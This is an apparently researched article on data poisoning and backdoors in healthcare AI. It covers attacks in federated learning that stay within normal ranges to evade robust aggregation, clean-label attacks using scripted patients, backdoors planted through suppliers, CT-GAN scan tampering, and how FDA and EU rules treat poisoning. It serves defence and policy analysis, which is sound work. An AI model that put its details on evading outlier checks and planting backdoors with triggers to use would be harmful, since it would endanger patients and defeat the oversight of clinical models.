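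Even for the analyst, 250 images may be too few. Suppose the group accounts for 5% of a million X-rays, and a tenth of its images show pneumonia. The archive would hold 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from the group, and adding 250 false ones would make less than 5% of the group's pneumonia images false. The correct records would counteract the false ones, as in the earlier example of the metal marker. An attacker could avoid this by adding a rare mark to the false images, but the model would then miss pneumonia only in patients whose scans carry that mark.

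### Whether 100 to 500 records are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) wrote in the preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned records can compromise a health-care model "regardless of dataset size". Abtahi made a slightly weaker claim in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), saying that this many can be enough in some settings.

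The journal paper lists six kinds of model, with attack success rates of 60% or more. Most of the evidence comes from simulations or from general benchmarks, such as everyday photographs and standard language tasks. Medical images appear only in the entry for convolutional image networks, alongside general images.

Some citations don't fit the numbers beside them. The entry for vision transformers cites a 2018 paper, but that design dates from 2020. The entry for language models covers the same range of sizes as Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, but it cites a different paper and gives training sets of 1 million to 100 million tokens, whereas that experiment used billions. A note lists ten further studies in a supplement, which may be the source of the figures.

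Other experiments fall below and above the range. About 47 images were enough to poison a small X-ray classifier. But 100 documents were too few at every model size in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, and *SilentCall* needed 750 examples.

Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why the number of poisoned records needed stays constant. If training goes through the data three to five times, the model sees 250 poisoned records 750 to 1,250 times, no matter how many clean records there are. This explanation leaves out competition from clean records, so it fits a backdoor with a rare trigger much better than a false association with a common group of patients.

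### Training across hospitals without sharing records

In *federated learning*, hospitals train one model together without pooling their data. A coordinator sends out the current weights. Each hospital trains them on its own records and returns the change, and the coordinator adds the average change to the shared model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

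Here $K$ is the number of hospitals and $u_k$ is the change from hospital $k$.

A dishonest hospital doesn't need to poison its records, because it can send any change to the model's weights. In a group of 50, it could multiply its change by 50 to cancel the effect of averaging. Coordinators can respond with *Byzantine-robust aggregation*, which limits the influence of changes that are far from the rest, for example by taking the median change for each weight instead of the average.

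Abtahi and colleagues cite attacks that evade such methods by staying within the normal range. Suppose honest hospitals' changes to one weight lie between −0.02 and 0.02 and average zero. A hospital that always sends 0.02 would pass a check for outliers. It moves the average by only 0.0004 a round, but after 500 rounds the weight has drifted by 0.2, provided training on the other hospitals' data doesn't reverse this. That training would hardly reverse it if the weight matters only when a rare trigger is present. Some privacy protocols can also help this attacker by restricting the coordinator from inspecting each hospital's change.

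An employee who plants records at an honest hospital should be easier to catch. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 250 poisoned records among the 20,000 at one of 50 hospitals, and say statistical checks would miss them because they make up only 0.025% of the million records combined. But they make up about 1.25% of that hospital's own records, slightly above the lowest rate at which Tamang's detectors found poisoned X-rays. Each hospital should therefore search its own records before it takes part in any averaging.

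The paper treats the European Health Data Space, a scheme to connect health data across the 27 EU countries, as a much larger version of the same problem. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the scheme's detailed measures, and Abtahi and colleagues want these to include robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

### Scripted patients and compromised suppliers

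The scenario with scripted patients requires no access to computers. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits book ordinary appointments and describe symptoms from a script. Some report unusual heart symptoms, play them down as stress and add that the trouble began after a change of diet. An *AI scribe*, software that turns consultations into notes, accurately records what they say. The health system later trains its diagnostic models on the notes.

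If the recruits are healthy, their tests will be normal and their records will correctly show no heart disease, so this would be a clean-label attack. Every record would accurately state what the patient said and what the tests found, but a model could still learn that these symptoms are harmless when the patient mentions a change of diet.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, based on payments of $100 to $400 per recruit. The appointments would cost more, and hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for over a year. The researchers know of no precedent.

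An attack through a supplier could reach many more patients at once. In this scenario, someone plants a backdoor in a general medical model while the vendor is training it, and each institution that buys the model then fine-tunes it. Abtahi and colleagues compare this to SolarWinds, in which attackers got into a software company's build process and reached thousands of its customers. The comparison supports the claim that attackers can exploit trust in a supplier. It is less useful for judging whether the backdoor would last, because ordinary malicious code doesn't fade when a customer retrains a model. The scenario assumes a backdoor built to survive fine-tuning, but the backdoors in Li and colleagues' experiments faded.

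Buyers often have little information they can use to check a device. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many generative devices use other companies' models, with limited transparency about the training data. When such a device makes an error, it is hard to tell whether the device or the underlying model caused it.

### Comparing versions and vendors

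Abtahi and colleagues propose a framework, MEDLEY, that runs several models on the same patients and examines where they disagree. A hospital might compare its current classifier with the two previous versions and with other vendors' products. Models can disagree even when none has been attacked, and expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, according to the paper. The hospital would therefore record the normal pattern of disagreement first, then look for a sudden rise in one group of patients.

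Counting disagreements between two models within each group of X-rays can reveal a backdoor that would be hard to notice in the total. Suppose two models disagree on 4% of 100,000 X-rays a year, or 4,000. A backdoor then makes one model miss 60 pneumonias that the other still catches, all in a group of 1,000 X-rays. The total rises to about 4,060, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Within the group, disagreements rise from about 40 to about 100, which is far too large an increase to be chance. A hospital that examined this group could notice the problem within months.

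But the comparison works only if the other model lacks the backdoor. Poisoned records usually stay in the archive, so two versions trained after the attacker planted them may both miss the same 60 patients. An older, clean version's outputs would still differ, as long as the hospital keeps running it. Using different architectures may not help, since they can all learn the backdoor from the same false records.

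One of the paper's rules could lead a hospital to dismiss an attack. If models with different architectures agree with one another but not with earlier versions, Abtahi and colleagues take this as a sign of a legitimate shift, such as a change in medical practice. But models retrained on a newly poisoned archive would produce the same pattern. Comparing models from different vendors is safer if the vendors used separate data and separate pretrained networks, which a hospital would have to confirm.

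Abtahi and colleagues call MEDLEY unvalidated. They haven't measured how much computing it needs, how many alerts it would produce or how many of those would be false, and they want a prospective trial before any clinical use. For the pneumonia scenario, their first line of defence is to validate inputs and use spectral signatures. As calculated earlier, spectral signatures would probably miss 250 poisoned images among a million.

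They also recommend models with tightly constrained outputs. Dynasmile, a program that analyses videos of smiles for orthodontists, reduces each video to 13 facial landmarks and 8 measurements. Software can then reject measurements that no human face could have. This would expose a crude attack but miss a wrong measurement within the normal range.

### Privacy law

To spot scripted patients, a hospital would have to compare visits across many people. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, particularly HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in the EU, make this harder. Most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Anti-discrimination laws also make it risky to treat certain patients as suspicious.

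The paper calls this a paradox because a hospital needs evidence to justify the analysis but can get that evidence only by doing the analysis. According to the paper, both laws nonetheless permit data processing for health-care operations and legitimate security interests. It describes the remaining obstacles as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. The hospital would need a formal monitoring protocol, a documented reason for using the data and safeguards against discrimination.

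A search limited to training data might raise fewer objections. The hospital could leave a suspicious record out of the training set without accusing the patient or changing their care. But if it left out too many records of genuine patients with unusual symptoms, the next version of the model would work less well for similar patients.

### Tampered scans in a hospital network

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that can add signs of lung cancer to a CT scan, or remove them, in milliseconds. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic fake images by training against a second that learns to tell them from real ones. In a covert penetration test, a staged attack that looks for weaknesses, they intercepted and altered CT scans in an active hospital network.

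Three radiologists and a cancer-screening model were highly susceptible to the altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) gives the radiologists' experience as two, five and seven years. In the blind trial, the screening model, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

Adversarial training would not stop this attack, because the altered scan appears to show a tumour and a model that reports cancer has read the image correctly. A radiologist who checks the same file can reach the same wrong diagnosis. A digital signature from the scanner would reveal the change. Without one, the radiologist could write a report that matches the altered scan, and both would enter the archive as a poisoned record.

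The test shows that an attacker could reach scans at one hospital several years ago, but it can't be used to estimate how many hospitals have the same weakness today.

### What a lack of reported attacks can show

Cyberattacks on hospitals are well documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Hospitals notice such attacks quickly because their systems stop working.

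A poisoned clinical model would keep working. Abtahi and colleagues do not present any of their scenarios as a documented incident, and Karolinska Institutet stresses that the paper does not claim health systems are currently under attack. How reassuring a lack of reports is depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. If there have been $n$ attacks, and each becomes public with probability $d$ independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of them is

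$$(1-d)^n$$

If half of all attacks became public, the chance of five attacks all staying hidden would be about 3%. If only 1% became public, the chance of a hundred all staying hidden would be about 37%. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that there haven't been many obvious attacks, but weak evidence against ones that are hard to notice. Nobody has measured $d$, the probability that an attack becomes public, for clinical models.

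Reporting systems may keep the number of reported attacks low. American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a tumour missed because of a backdoor looks like any other missed tumour. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to develop a way to report suspected manipulation.

A falsehood planted in a medical chatbot's sources may be easier to trace, since anyone can search the web for a distinctive invented claim. To establish data poisoning, an investigator would then have to show that the chatbot had learned the claim in training and had not just fetched the page that contained it.

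### FDA rules when a model changes

The binding American rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. When manufacturers apply to market such a device, they must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after release. They must also provide regular security updates, issue faster ones for critical flaws and list the device's software components. The February 2026 guidance explains how to comply but is not binding.

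When an update requires a new application, section 524B applies to that application. The FDA recommends less documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, for example a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. The example doesn't mention retraining, so the FDA may not have had it in mind. A manufacturer might still put retraining in this category because it changes only the network's weights, even though retraining is how newly poisoned records get into a model.

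Similarly, the list of components must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but need not include the X-rays a classifier learned from. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers assess how a vulnerability affects every version still in use, which is more useful for a product with many releases.

In a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe where their training data came from, who labelled it and how they track dataset versions. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Testing on data from other sites may reveal that a model relies on a quirk of one hospital, but it probably won't reveal a backdoor.

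The draft also describes how to monitor a device after release, including checks for corrupted inputs and changes in the patient population. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The draft is not in force, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

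Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA for focusing on gradual loss of performance rather than on attacks, but the FDA documents they cite date from 2017 to 2023. The agency's reviewers seem to have paid more attention to attacks since then. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in security questions specific to AI, including questions about data poisoning. Some of these questions are about products that don't connect to the internet.

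Manufacturers can have many updates approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which specifies the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Once the agency has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it covers without another application, but must carry them out exactly as planned. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and six scenarios to show when a manufacturer needs a new submission instead.

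The plan therefore sets in advance how much testing each new version gets. If it requires only good accuracy on clean images, a backdoored version could pass. A manufacturer could also commit to screening new training records, computing new attacks against each version and keeping an old version for comparison.

The FDA has so far only sought feedback on how to regulate generative models in medical devices. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper that raises the possibility of monitoring a device's underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that the paper sets no current expectations. Some clinical software falls outside medical device rules. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech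 Company* (2026) points to FDA guidance from January 2026 on when decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both data poisoning and evasion attacks. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test against or set a minimum robust accuracy, so Abtahi and colleagues are right that the Act lacks a specific requirement for adversarial testing.

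These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force have postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, some from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, points out that the Act will then apply in addition to the EU's existing device regulations.

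Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have the system's conformity assessed again. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the American change control plan and makes the first assessment just as important. If the planned checks don't cover poisoning, later versions can change within the plan without anyone having to test for it.

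The Act also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that this could make problems easier to detect, but that poisoning may become visible only months or years later, after patients have been harmed.
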